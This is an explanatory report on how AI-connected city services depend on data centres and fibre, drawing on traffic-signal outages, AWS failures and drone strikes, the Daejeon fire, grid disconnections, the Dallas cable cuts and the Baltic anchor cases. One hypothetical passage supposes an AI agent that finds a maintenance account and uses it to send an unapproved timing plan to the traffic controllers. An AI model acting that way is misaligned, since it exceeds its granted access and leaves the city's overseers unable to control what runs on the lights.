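# Data centres, fibre networks and aviation systems as targets in AI-connected cities

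## What ties a city's services to data centres, fibre and AI?

In an AI-connected city, services rely on AI systems. These systems run largely in data centres, and the city's equipment reaches them over telecommunications networks. A data centre is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers, with its own power and cooling. The networks are mostly optical fibre, strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Road traffic, card payments, airports, water and electricity all depend on this arrangement to some degree. This dependence exposes a city to breakdowns, attacks, and AI systems that take harmful actions nobody asked for.

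Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, the economy or government. Jabbour argues in *When data centres become targets* that once AI is part of payments, logistics, health care and public services, a computing outage begins to resemble a power cut, because disruption spreads from one sector to others. This is one author's view, but governments have taken a similar one. The United Kingdom announced in 2024 that data centres would join energy and water as critical national infrastructure, and the European Union's NIS2 rules on cybersecurity cover data centre and cloud providers.

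### One signal, out and back

Traffic lights are the easiest service to follow from end to end because anyone can see the result. A city might run a few thousand signals under one adaptive control system, which changes the timing of the lights as traffic changes. When a car reaches a red light, a detector, such as a wire loop under the asphalt or a camera on a mast, registers it and sends the reading to the controller, a small computer in a kerbside cabinet that switches the lamps. The reading then travels over fibre to a data centre some kilometres away, where a model trained on past traffic predicts the queues for the next few minutes and computes a new division of green time. The new timing returns over the same fibre, and the controller applies it and turns the light green.

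Most parts of this city already exist somewhere. London moved almost 4,000 junctions, 1,500 pedestrian crossings and more than 16,000 detectors to a cloud-based control system in two weeks, according to Transport for London's *TfL and Yunex successfully complete world leading upgrade to London's traffic signal* (2024). GHSA's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals* (2025) reports that the state had AI-based software on 2,500 signals by July 2025. An AI controller has run the lights at one busy intersection in California since August 2025. It tracks cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians and simulates the traffic up to ten times a second. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that it cut time spent in traffic there by about 30 percent.

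The effect of a failed link depends on which link it is. A dead detector does little harm at first. The lights keep changing, but the model works with missing or false data. For example, a faulty loop can register a waiting car all day, which gives green time to an empty side street. ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* describes an AI system that coordinates single junctions, whole roads or whole districts by time of day, and lists incomplete and inaccurate data among the system's remaining limits.

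A break in the fibre is more serious, because readings no longer reach the data centre and new timings no longer come back, but the signals stay on. In SCATS, an adaptive system that began in Sydney, a central manager can supervise up to 64 regional computers, each of which coordinates up to 250 junctions. If a connection between these tiers drops, the signals keep running with modified behaviour, and the controller can store timings for this purpose, according to the manufacturer's text in Road Traffic Technology's *The SCATS® Specialists*. Transport for NSW's *Technical Direction on Traffic Signals in Microsimulation* (2018) lists isolation as one of three operating modes. During a break, the city loses the ability to adjust each junction to its neighbours and to current traffic.

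A data centre failure affects every junction that depends on it at the same time. Something similar happened in Łódź, Poland, when a traffic control server failed on Monday 23 February 2026. Lights at the city's most important junctions flashed amber instead of switching to fixed timing, in which they change at pre-set intervals regardless of traffic, and traffic jammed. A restart gradually brought the signals back, but on Tuesday the system failed again at several junctions and the city put all its signals on fixed timing, according to Polsat News' *Chaos na skrzyżowaniach w Łodzi. Awaria paraliżuje miasto, powołano sztab kryzysowy* (2026). Fixed timing is a fallback, meaning the simpler automatic or manual mode to which a system returns when its normal control fails.

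A failure is hardest to notice when a model produces bad results while everything around it works. The traffic lights still change and the connections stay up, but the queues grow. San Anselmo's software can only select signal plans from an approved list, so a bad prediction may lead it to choose a poor plan but not an unapproved one.

The last component is the traffic signal cabinet, which holds the controller and a conflict monitor. According to the US Access Board, the monitor checks the voltages to the lamps for combinations that must never occur, such as green on two crossing roads. Under the Texas transport department's *Traffic Signals Manual*, the signals should flash red in every direction when the monitor detects a malfunction. This is a simple example of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly, and it needs neither the fibre nor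 the model. Many other services have much less local backup. For example, a card terminal that cannot reach the bank may take a few payments offline, or none.

### Machines that handle data and machines that move things

Engineers divide the equipment in this chain into information technology (IT), which handles data in systems such as email, billing and file servers, and operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, counts transportation systems and building automation as OT and finds OT in all critical infrastructures. In the imagined city, the detector and the roadside controller are OT, and the mayor's email is IT. The model in the data centre is harder to classify because it runs on the same sort of server as the email, but its output directs traffic.

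The main device in OT is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches equipment such as pumps, valves and signals. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026) reports that Georgia's highway managers rely on PLCs, fibre, sensors and cameras. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems gather readings from many controllers, show them to operators on screens and pass commands back to the controllers.

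A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could enter, disrupt or mislead it. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems*, a template for agencies buying such a system, includes a sample requirement for access from the agency's own traffic centre, its network, another agency's centre, the roadside cabinets and the internet. An agency can remove items from this list, and each one it keeps saves staff a trip but gives defenders another access point to protect. Detectors are also part of the attack surface, because false readings can mislead a model even if nobody breaks into a computer.

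### The Purdue model and AI's place in it

The usual model of such networks sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. According to SANS, a security training organisation, it dates from the early 1990s, when researchers at Purdue University set out to define how industrial control systems should relate to business networks. The version below follows *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (Santander Pelaez, 2023). Its last column comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 as joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries. The column for the imagined city is approximate because a signal network differs from a factory.

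| Level | Typical contents | In the imagined city | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Detectors, cameras, lamps | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Controller in the roadside cabinet | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
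| 2: local supervisory | Operator screens and SCADA for one process | Computer that coordinates one district | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Engineering workstations, archives of past readings | Traffic management centre | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4: business networks | Office computers, phones, print servers | Transport department's offices | Language models and AI agents for office workflows; analysis of IT and OT data together |
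| 5: enterprise networks | Organisation-wide email, billing and backup | City-wide IT | As at level 4 |

A buffer zone between levels 3 and 4 separates OT from IT. It is meant to keep an intruder in the office network from reaching the pumps or the lights.

AI is used on both sides of that zone. Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a classification, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in answer to a request, typically work at levels 4 and 5, in some cases on data exported from the OT network. CISA and its partners also place AI agents at levels 4 and 5. These agents plan actions and carry them out with tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. The split makes engineering sense because a controller needs a quick answer in a known form, and developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce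 different answers. This variation matters much more in a signal plan than in a draft memo.

But the guidance describes typical uses, and some products no longer fit them neatly. Miovision, a Canadian traffic technology company, sells a cloud platform with a generative AI assistant that covers the whole cycle of retiming signals, from analysis through review to deployment, according to ERTICO's *Miovision launches AI powered traffic optimisation solution*. Payne (2026), in *Miovision launches AI traffic signal platform*, reports that the platform generates new timing plans automatically and lets engineers adjust the signals remotely. Plans still go through review before they go live, but a language model at the office end of the map now helps produce the timing plans that a level 1 controller will run.

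Cloud control also makes the Purdue model harder to apply. The optimiser in the imagined city does the work of level 2 or 3, but it runs in a data centre, where Santander Pelaez would expect to find level 5 systems such as email servers. He accepts that supervisory systems can run in the cloud but insists that they must be protected. In July 2023, however, he counted 499 operator screens for industrial processes that were open to anyone on the internet. HSToday's *IoT Devices Make Municipal Infrastructure an Easy Target for Cyberattackers*, a commentary on US public agencies, argues that contractors and maintenance firms also link networks that are separate on paper by connecting to them. The Purdue model is therefore best read as a plan for how networks should be separated.

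### What a city can lose

Security specialists distinguish availability, integrity and confidentiality. Availability is timely and reliable access to a system, and Łódź lost it when its server failed.

Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the equipment. In April 2025, pedestrians in three Californian cities pressed crosswalk buttons and heard AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg instead of the usual spoken instructions. Palo Alto then switched off the audible feature, and the state transport department put its affected crossings on timers, according to TRT World's *California crosswalks roast Silicon Valley tech bros with fake Musk, Zuckerberg voices*. Switching off the audio turned a loss of integrity into a loss of availability for blind pedestrians, who most need the spoken instructions.

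Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. According to Transport for London's *TfL unveils ambitious five-year plan to cut congestion* (2026), London is expanding a network of AI cameras that distinguish pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users and lorries, and the boroughs will get access to findings from more than 1,000 of them. If an outsider copied detailed movement records from a network like this, residents would lose privacy even though the city's lights kept working. CISA and its partners warn that stolen engineering documents, such as network diagrams and equipment inventories, stay useful to an adversary for years, so the harm from a theft may only begin much later.

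### Accident, attacker, or the AI itself

An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault, a mistake or the weather. The Łódź failure was an accident, as far as anyone knows. RMF24's *Wielka awaria w Łodzi. Działa sztab kryzysowy* reported that the city ruled out hacking and outside involvement while it was still looking for the cause. Harm from a model that predicts badly is also an accident.

A human attacker intends harm, or at least mischief, and may use AI for part of the job. In the crosswalk case, AI played a small part. It supplied the voices, while a person apparently went to about 20 intersections, one after another, according to a WIRED report that SoylentNews reposted as *The Dumbest Hack of the Year Exposed a Very Real Problem*. The police never identified the person.

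The remaining source is an AI system that takes a harmful action without being instructed to. Suppose the imagined city asks an agent to shorten delays on one main road, and the agent finds a maintenance account and uses it to send an unapproved plan to the controllers. No equipment failed, and nobody meant to harm the city. If an outsider had tricked the agent into doing this, it would count as a human attack, because the outsider would have intended the harm.

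Attacks and accidents can look identical to the public, and telling them apart takes time. In November 2026 a run of outages in the United States halted flights for hours and disrupted banks, and many people suspected an attack. According to Tangermann (2026) in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, banking and security officials told Congress that organisations had overwhelmed their own systems by rushing out updates to protect against AI-equipped hackers. The homeland security secretary was 98 percent certain that there had been no cyberattack. On that account the outages were accidents, though they happened because organisations rushed to protect themselves from attackers.

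Accidental outages are the best evidence of what a failure does to a city. CISA and its partners use NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. In the simplest form, risk = *p* × *C*, and an accidental outage measures only *C*. If someone had disabled the Łódź server on purpose, the first morning would probably have been much the same, with amber lights, traffic jams and a crisis team.

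The outage provides no such information about *p*. Engineers can estimate how often a server will fail by counting past failures, because worn hardware and software bugs cause failures at a fairly steady rate. The probability of an attack depends on whether somebody wants to attack, has the skill and access, and expects to gain by it, so ten more crashes in Łódź would not change it.

Even *C* carries over imperfectly from breakdowns to attacks. A breakdown can happen at any hour, but an attacker can wait for the evening rush and target the fallback as well as the main system. Other attackers cause far less disruption than a crashed server does. The person behind the crosswalk voices embarrassed several city governments and silenced an aid for blind pedestrians, but nobody was injured.

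## What happens to a city when a data centre is attacked or fails?

The server that failed in Łódź controlled one service in one city. A data centre holds thousands of servers for many customers, so an outage there can disrupt banks, shops and government offices at once. How long the disruption lasts depends mostly on the cause. Staff can usually fix a software fault within a day, but a fire or a drone strike can destroy data permanently.

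### What a data centre needs to run

Computers stop almost at once without electricity, so data centres put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the grid and the machines. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, describes the main designs. In most, batteries take over instantly and carry the load until a diesel generator starts. In another, a spinning flywheel supplies power until a diesel engine gets up to speed. The batteries last only a short time, so if the generator fails to start, the servers soon shut down. Large batteries are also a fire risk.

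Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat. Chillers, pumps and fans carry it away, and if they stop, staff have to shut down the servers before the heat damages them. A building management system runs this equipment, along with alarms and often the door locks. A bad sensor reading or a wrong command in that system can stop a working chiller. The data centre also needs its fibre connections, because without them the city cannot reach the servers, even if they are still running.

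The software that manages the cloud sits on top of all this. It decides which physical machine runs which customer's program, and it assigns storage and network addresses. When it fails, the machines themselves may still work. On 11 November 2026, the Tokyo region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had this kind of failure for nearly six hours. Servers that were already running carried on, but many customers could not start new ones, according to *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), an entry in AWS's public event log. A traffic model already running in that region would probably have kept timing the lights until something forced it to restart.

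### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions and divide each region into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and networking, and is designed to keep running if other zones in the region fail. AWS had three zones in its United Arab Emirates region when Iran began striking Gulf states in March 2026, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks.

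At about 4:30 pm local time on Sunday 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one of the UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire, so the backup power, which is meant for grid failures, did not help. AWS at first told customers only of a "localized power issue" and did not mention the objects until about five hours later.

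On the first night, AWS's main storage service, S3, kept working normally because it is built to survive the loss of one whole zone. AWS said customers who had spread their systems across the zones were also unaffected. Customers who relied on the lost zone alone had more difficulty moving to the two remaining zones. Demand there rose, so new servers took longer to get, and the software that assigns network addresses kept returning errors.

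A second zone lost power at about ten the next morning. S3 then began to fail for both reading and writing, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, and the web console they use to manage their systems broke down. Servers in the third zone kept running, though some services there had problems because they relied on the other two zones.

An AWS zone in Bahrain failed the same morning. In the notices preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS reported trouble there three minutes before it reported the new trouble in the UAE. The notices date the failures in Bahrain and in the second UAE zone to Monday, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates all the damage to Sunday.

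AWS confirmed early on Tuesday, Gulf time, that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another had hit close to a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and in some cases firefighting added water damage, which can ruin electronics.

AWS first expected recovery to take hours, then at least a day, and on 30 April it said several months. W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cites a Reuters report of a second disruption in Bahrain in March. In April another zone there failed and the whole region became unavailable. A later article, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media said it was destroyed. In its own log, AWS reported only that a second zone was disrupted.

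On 15 September 2026 AWS said it could not recover anything customers had stored only in its Bahrain region, because damage across several zones had exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. It also could not recover anything held only in the first UAE zone to be hit. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, calls this a permanent loss of customer data, which is a fair reading of AWS's more careful wording. Work continued on the other two UAE zones. AWS had described one of them as operating normally in March, and it does not explain in its log what happened to that zone in between.

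AWS began urging customers to move when the first Bahrain zone failed, and most did so before the second failure took the region down. In March, Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* said many were already running from other parts of the world. These customers had some weeks of warning, which a city would not get if its data centre suddenly caught fire.

### Which effects on the public are confirmed?

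AWS has confirmed the damage to its buildings and services, but the effects on people in the Gulf are less certain. Four large UAE banks had intermittent failures of their apps or phone banking: Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* named them on 3 March but said the link to AWS was unclear. Six months later a Reuters report, carried in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, said the AWS outages had affected some banking operations. It relied on one unnamed person and did not name the banks. The outages therefore probably disrupted some banking, but nobody has shown publicly how much.

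The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the data company Snowflake also reported disruptions. Tom's Hardware attributes these to the AWS failure, which is consistent with their timing.

Claims about airports and the stock exchange have much weaker support. Neither The National nor Tom's Hardware lists an airport or an exchange among the services that went down. Their only mention of airlines is a warning from Vibin Shaju of the security company Trellix, who told The National that trouble in one cloud can spread to airline booking systems. Airports and exchanges may also close for safety during a war, so a closure alone would not show that a computer had failed.

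Unlike accidental outages, the strikes provide some evidence about the likelihood of attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment on the claim. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. At least one armed force therefore regards a commercial data centre as a target in wartime, but this is weak evidence of the risk to a city at peace.

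### An empty address in Virginia

AWS's Northern Virginia region failed on the night of 19 October 2025, though nobody had attacked it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault was in software that updates Domain Name System (DNS) records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. DNS is the directory that turns a service's name into the numerical address of a machine.

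One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should answer requests. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, each from a different availability zone. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was new, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main record the plan was long out of date, and it overwrote a newer one. Another Enactor, which had just finished its own work and was clearing away old plans, then deleted the outdated plan. Because that plan was now live, DynamoDB's record was left with no addresses. The automation could not repair this, so staff repaired it by hand.

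AWS ran three Enactors so that losing one would not matter, but the fault could arise only because more than one was running.

Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the record in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. While the database was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its registrations with many of them. It then tried to renew them all, but so many were waiting that they expired before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several measures before limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

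The backlog then delayed the network settings of new servers. Some of these servers failed automatic health checks and were taken out of service, then put back when they passed the next check. This cycling overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a failing zone. The failover also removed working capacity. Connections recovered after engineers turned it off.

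Servers that were already running kept working, as they did in Tokyo a year later, but people who phoned organisations that use AWS's call-centre product heard busy tones, error messages or silence. A city that ran its helpline on that product would have been hard to reach for much of the day, even if its traffic lights kept working.

### A battery fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a South Korean government data centre, while workers were moving the batteries of the backup power supply. The fire burned for most of a day. The interior ministry first counted 647 government systems out of action. The fire had directly hit only 96 of them, and staff had shut down the other 551 because the temperature and humidity controls had stopped working. People lost access to the main portal for government services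 and to post office banking, and recovery took many weeks.

The worst loss was a shared drive where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no copy outside the building. This fire was an accident, but the data that drones destroyed in the Gulf was also lost because no copy existed elsewhere.

### When data centres drop off the grid

A data centre can also endanger the city around it while protecting itself. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States, in an area dense with data centres. Equipment at both ends of the line tried three times to switch it back on, as it should, because many line faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, and the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, according to NERC. Each short circuit cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal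 for less than a tenth of a second.

Batteries can bridge a dip that short, and most UPS designs then return to the grid within moments. But at many of the data centres, the controls also counted the dips. After three within a minute, they typically switched the building to its own generators, where it stayed until somebody switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres, and the utility disconnected none of it.

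Power stations cannot cut their output that fast. For a few moments they supply more power than is being used, which speeds up their generators and raises the frequency of the whole grid. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2024 the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7 percent above normal, and operators brought both back down. NERC saw no threat to reliability that evening, but it was concerned that grid planners, who had long prepared for losing a large power station, had not prepared for losing this much demand.

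A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took out a power line in Northern Virginia just before eight in the morning. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid, according to PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group that had been drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect too. PJM's total demand fell by almost 4 percent. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand in nine minutes, within the 30-minute limit, and reported no significant effect on reliability.

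The second wave is worrying because each data centre made a reasonable choice for its own customers, but together those choices made the disturbance worse for everyone else. The chair of PJM's operating committee said that the data centres were too sensitive and were disconnecting too early. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reported that NERC examined about 33,000 MW of working data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of it would behave in a disturbance. The industry's trade group replied that new guidance should reflect the equipment's technical limits and should not single out one kind of customer.

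NERC's demands since then have moved from advice towards rules. In September 2025 it issued recommendations, and the answers showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), its highest level of alert, followed on 4 May 2026 with seven actions. They include:

- collecting each site's protection settings, so that planners can model when it will disconnect
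- testing new sites before they enter service, where possible with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal
- installing recorders that capture how a site behaves in a disturbance
- setting up direct communication between grid operators and data centres

Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by 3 August. They did not have to carry out the actions, and the alert placed no duty on the data centres.

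FERC, the federal energy regulator, issued its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) in July, giving NERC until 31 December to submit enforceable standards. The draft passed its final industry ballot in October and would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more connected to lines of at least 100 kilovolts, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

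But this first set leaves out the rule that would have mattered most in Virginia, one setting the minimum voltage disturbance that a data centre must ride through without disconnecting from the grid. PJM expects that rule in 2027. Texas's grid operator is already putting mandatory ride-through rules into effect, according to Bell (2026) in *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers*.

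### What would a second region have saved?

A complete copy in another region would have protected data against the drones and the Daejeon fire, and would have helped with much of the Virginia outage. During that outage, customers who kept a live copy of their DynamoDB tables in another region could still use it, although changes passed slowly between that copy and Virginia.

How much data a city loses, and how soon its services return, depends on how much it pays for backup. Planners set a recovery point, which is how much recent data the city can tolerate losing, and a recovery time, which is how long it can wait for service. If the city only makes a nightly copy on cheap storage, it can lose up to a day of records, and staff must then rebuild the service on rented servers. After the first strike, Gulf customers looking for new servers had to compete with everyone else doing the same. A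 city that keeps servers ready in a second region avoids this competition, but it pays for them even in years when it doesn't need them.

Distance adds delay because light takes about a millisecond to cover 200 kilometres of fibre. A message from the Gulf to central Europe and back therefore needs roughly 50 milliseconds, even on a straight cable. That delay would not matter for a traffic model that updates its plan every few minutes, but it would slow a payment system that had to wait for the distant copy to confirm each transaction. The payment system can send transactions to the copy afterwards instead, but then the copy may lack the latest payments when the first region fails.

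A second region also has to work without the first, and a city cannot know whether it will until it has tried running from it. During the Virginia outage, some customers could not sign in to AWS's console in other regions. Users of one AWS data-analysis service could not run queries with ordinary AWS credentials anywhere in the world, because a step in the process still depended on Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but faulty account data then locked out legitimate users.

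InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage led engineers to debate designs that span regions and whether to leave the public cloud altogether. Those who left would no longer depend on one company's software, but they would still need a copy in a distant location, since the building that burned in Daejeon belonged to the government.

Laws on where data may be kept are the harder obstacle to recovery. AWS advised its UAE customers to recover in other regions, ideally in Europe, and to take account of any such laws. A ministry or bank that must keep its records in the country cannot recover abroad. It can use a second provider or a government site at home, which protects against a fire or a software fault but much less against a war that reaches the whole country. A legislature could allow an encrypted copy to be kept abroad for emergencies, but it would have to accept some foreign control over the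 machines that hold the copy and settle the terms in advance.

Stronger buildings mainly protect against physical attack. According to The Times of Israel, the UAE is considering spreading out a planned AI complex, putting parts of it underground and making it blast-resistant. Tom's Hardware notes that building underground would make an already costly project more expensive, and mentions drone defences as another option. Such measures make sense near a war, but they would not have prevented the empty DNS record, and batteries can also burn underground.

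Rehearsing recovery is probably the best value of these measures. After the Virginia outage, AWS began building tests for the recovery process that had failed, and a restore drill in Daejeon would have revealed that the shared drive had no outside copy. A city can also save money by deciding which services need a second region. Traffic lights may not, because they can run for a day on timings stored at the roadside, but land registries and hospital patient records do.

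## How do cut cables and intrusions in telecom networks reach city services?

A city can use a second copy of its data only while a working line leads to it. In the imagined city, a detector's reading leaves the kerbside cabinet on local fibre, usually in a plastic duct under the pavement. At a carrier's building, equipment combines it with the traffic of thousands of other customers. If the data centre buys its connection from a different carrier, the two networks have to connect, often at an internet exchange point, where many networks hand traffic to each other. Long-distance fibre, much of it beside railways and motorways, links cities. Submarine cables carry nearly 95 percent of data between continents, according to Hindustan Times' *Fears of cable cuts in Red Sea, internet disruptions rise*.

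Networks constantly exchange lists of the destinations they can reach. When a cable breaks, the routers at its ends withdraw the routes that used it, other routers choose the next best path, and traffic usually moves within minutes. The new path may be longer, which adds delay. It may also have too little capacity, so routers discard some packets, the small pieces into which networks divide data. Heavy packet loss breaks up phone calls and stalls payments.

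### Two contracts, one trench

Route diversity means carrying the same traffic over physically separate paths, so that one cut cannot stop it. A city that wants this will typically sign a contract with a second carrier, but that carrier's fibre may lie in the same duct as the first's. Carriers lease fibre and duct space from one another because digging up streets is expensive. A river may also have only one bridge with room for cables, and an office may have only one cable entrance. The city may not learn from its contracts that the lines share a path, since many contracts specify two addresses and a repair time but no route. Carriers also move circuits when they retire equipment or merge networks, so lines that were once separate can end up on the same path.

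Even a short stretch of shared duct can greatly increase the time that two lines are down together. Suppose each line is down 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If the lines fail independently, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. If a tenth of each line's downtime comes from damage to a duct they share, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year.

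### The Dallas outage

In the early afternoon of 19 September 2025, controllers at the Dallas approach control centre lost radar and some of their communications, according to a CNN report carried by WSVN. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights at Dallas-Fort Worth and Love Field. The FAA centre handles arrivals and departures at all the airports in the area, and it had a primary and a secondary data path.

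Reports differ on how long the stop lasted. FOX 4's *DFW Airport, Love Field disruption caused by 'multiple failures' of telecommunications equipment* gives about two hours, from 1:30 to 3:30 pm, followed by a slower release of flights. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* gives about five hours. The longer figure better reflects what passengers experienced. Between 3 and 6 pm, nine American Airlines aircraft left Dallas-Fort Worth, where about 100 normally leave every hour, according to Aviation Week's *Cut Cables Trigger Dallas Flight Disruptions*. The FAA could no longer release flights automatically, and its substitute methods were very slow.

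American cancelled more than 530 flights that day, diverted around 65 and estimated that the disruption affected more than 100,000 customers. Crews worked through the night but only partly repaired the system, and a second outage on Saturday morning stopped flights again for up to half an hour. Operations returned to normal that afternoon. The disruption stayed in north Texas, unlike the national ground stop of November 2026. American said the safety of its own aircraft, crews and customers had never been compromised. Government Technology's *Tech Outage Snarls Hundreds of Flights at Dallas-Area Airports* (2025) reports that the FAA did not immediately answer a question about the other aircraft in the area.

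In its public statement on Saturday, the FAA blamed multiple failures of a data service provided by Frontier, the local carrier, and said that its contractor L3Harris had failed to ensure that the redundancies worked. It did not mention cut fibre. But American's chief operating officer, David Seymour, told staff that the FAA had traced the problem to two cut cables, which affected both the primary and the secondary path. Frontier said that a contractor working for another carrier had cut its lines by accident. Frontier had an interest in blaming someone else, but its account agrees with what the FAA reportedly told American, so the cuts are about as well established as they can be without a published investigation.

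It is less clear why the backup failed. The two paths may have run so close together that one accident cut both, or they may have been far apart, with an unrepaired break in one when the other failed. TeckNexus' *DFW Airport telecom outage reveals ATC network weak points*, a trade site's commentary, treats Dallas as a case where the main and backup paths were vulnerable to the same failure, but this is an inference. L3Harris had advertised that using several local carriers ensures redundancy in its network, but it does not if the carriers' cables share a trench.

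Disconnecting the primary line on a quiet night shows whether the secondary line works at that moment, but not whether the two lines share a trench. To find that out, someone has to compare maps of where the cables actually run, and do so again whenever a carrier moves a circuit.

The FAA called the outage a clear example of outdated infrastructure and urged a move from analogue to digital systems. The failed service was an older type that reserves fixed time slots on a line for each stream of data. Newer equipment can redirect traffic more flexibly, but it still needs an intact path, and new cables are just as vulnerable to excavation damage.

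### Anchors in the Baltic

Anchors do the same kind of damage at sea, where it is harder to tell carelessness from sabotage. The table is based on Malay Mail's *Baltic Sea cable sabotage timeline* (2026), updated with later court rulings.

| Date | Cables damaged | Ship investigated | What investigators or courts concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 November 2024 | Two telecom cables | Yi Peng 3 | Swedish inquiry found no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing |
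| 25 December 2024 | Estlink 2 power cable and four telecom cables | Eagle S | Case dismissed in October 2025, revived on appeal in August 2026 |
| 26 January 2025 | Latvia–Sweden telecom cable | Vezhen | Swedish prosecutor ruled it an accident |
| 30–31 December 2025 | Two Finland–Estonia telecom cables and one Estonia–Sweden cable | Fitburg, for the Finland–Estonia cables | Captain and bosun convicted in November 2026 |
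| 2 January 2026 | Lithuania–Latvia telecom cable | A ship in Liepaja | Police had found no link to the ship by 5 January |

Most internet users would not have noticed the Baltic Sea cable cuts. After the November 2024 cuts, Aben, of the regional internet registry RIPE NCC, analysed measurements between fixed test machines in the region and found that 20 to 30 percent of the paths had become slower, with no sign of greater packet loss. *Analysing the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts with RIPE Atlas* (Viviers, 2025) reports that delays on selected paths rose by 5 to 20 milliseconds after the January 2025 cut, again without loss. When the Fitburg damaged a cable belonging to the Finnish operator Elisa, the company's service continued. Japan Today's *Authorities investigating damage to undersea telecom cable in Gulf of Finland* reported that Arelion, the Swedish owner of the other damaged cables, said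 the vast majority of its customers were unaffected.

The Fitburg verdict is the clearest finding of intent so far. The ship left St Petersburg with its anchor raised and the securing mechanism working, and the anchor went down before the ship left Russian waters. It then dragged along the seabed for about 130 kilometres, across nine cables and a gas pipeline, according to PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* (2026). The bosun helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. The court concluded that he and the captain must have known the anchor was down. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the bosun to two years and ten months. The captain intends to appeal.

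Prosecutors did not allege that the captain explicitly ordered the anchor lowered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026). The conviction therefore rests on what two sailors knew and kept doing, and does not establish that a government told them to do it.

In the similar Eagle S case, the Helsinki District Court found that the anchor's securing mechanism had failed and that only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could try them. The court's own statement gives jurisdiction as the reason for the dismissal, though Malay Mail gives lack of evidence. The appeal court accepted that the first drop of the anchor could have been an accident. But *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the crew then falsely told the authorities that both anchors were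 up and sailed on for about 90 kilometres, severing four more cables. The appeal court sent the case back for trial, though the three officers have left Finland.

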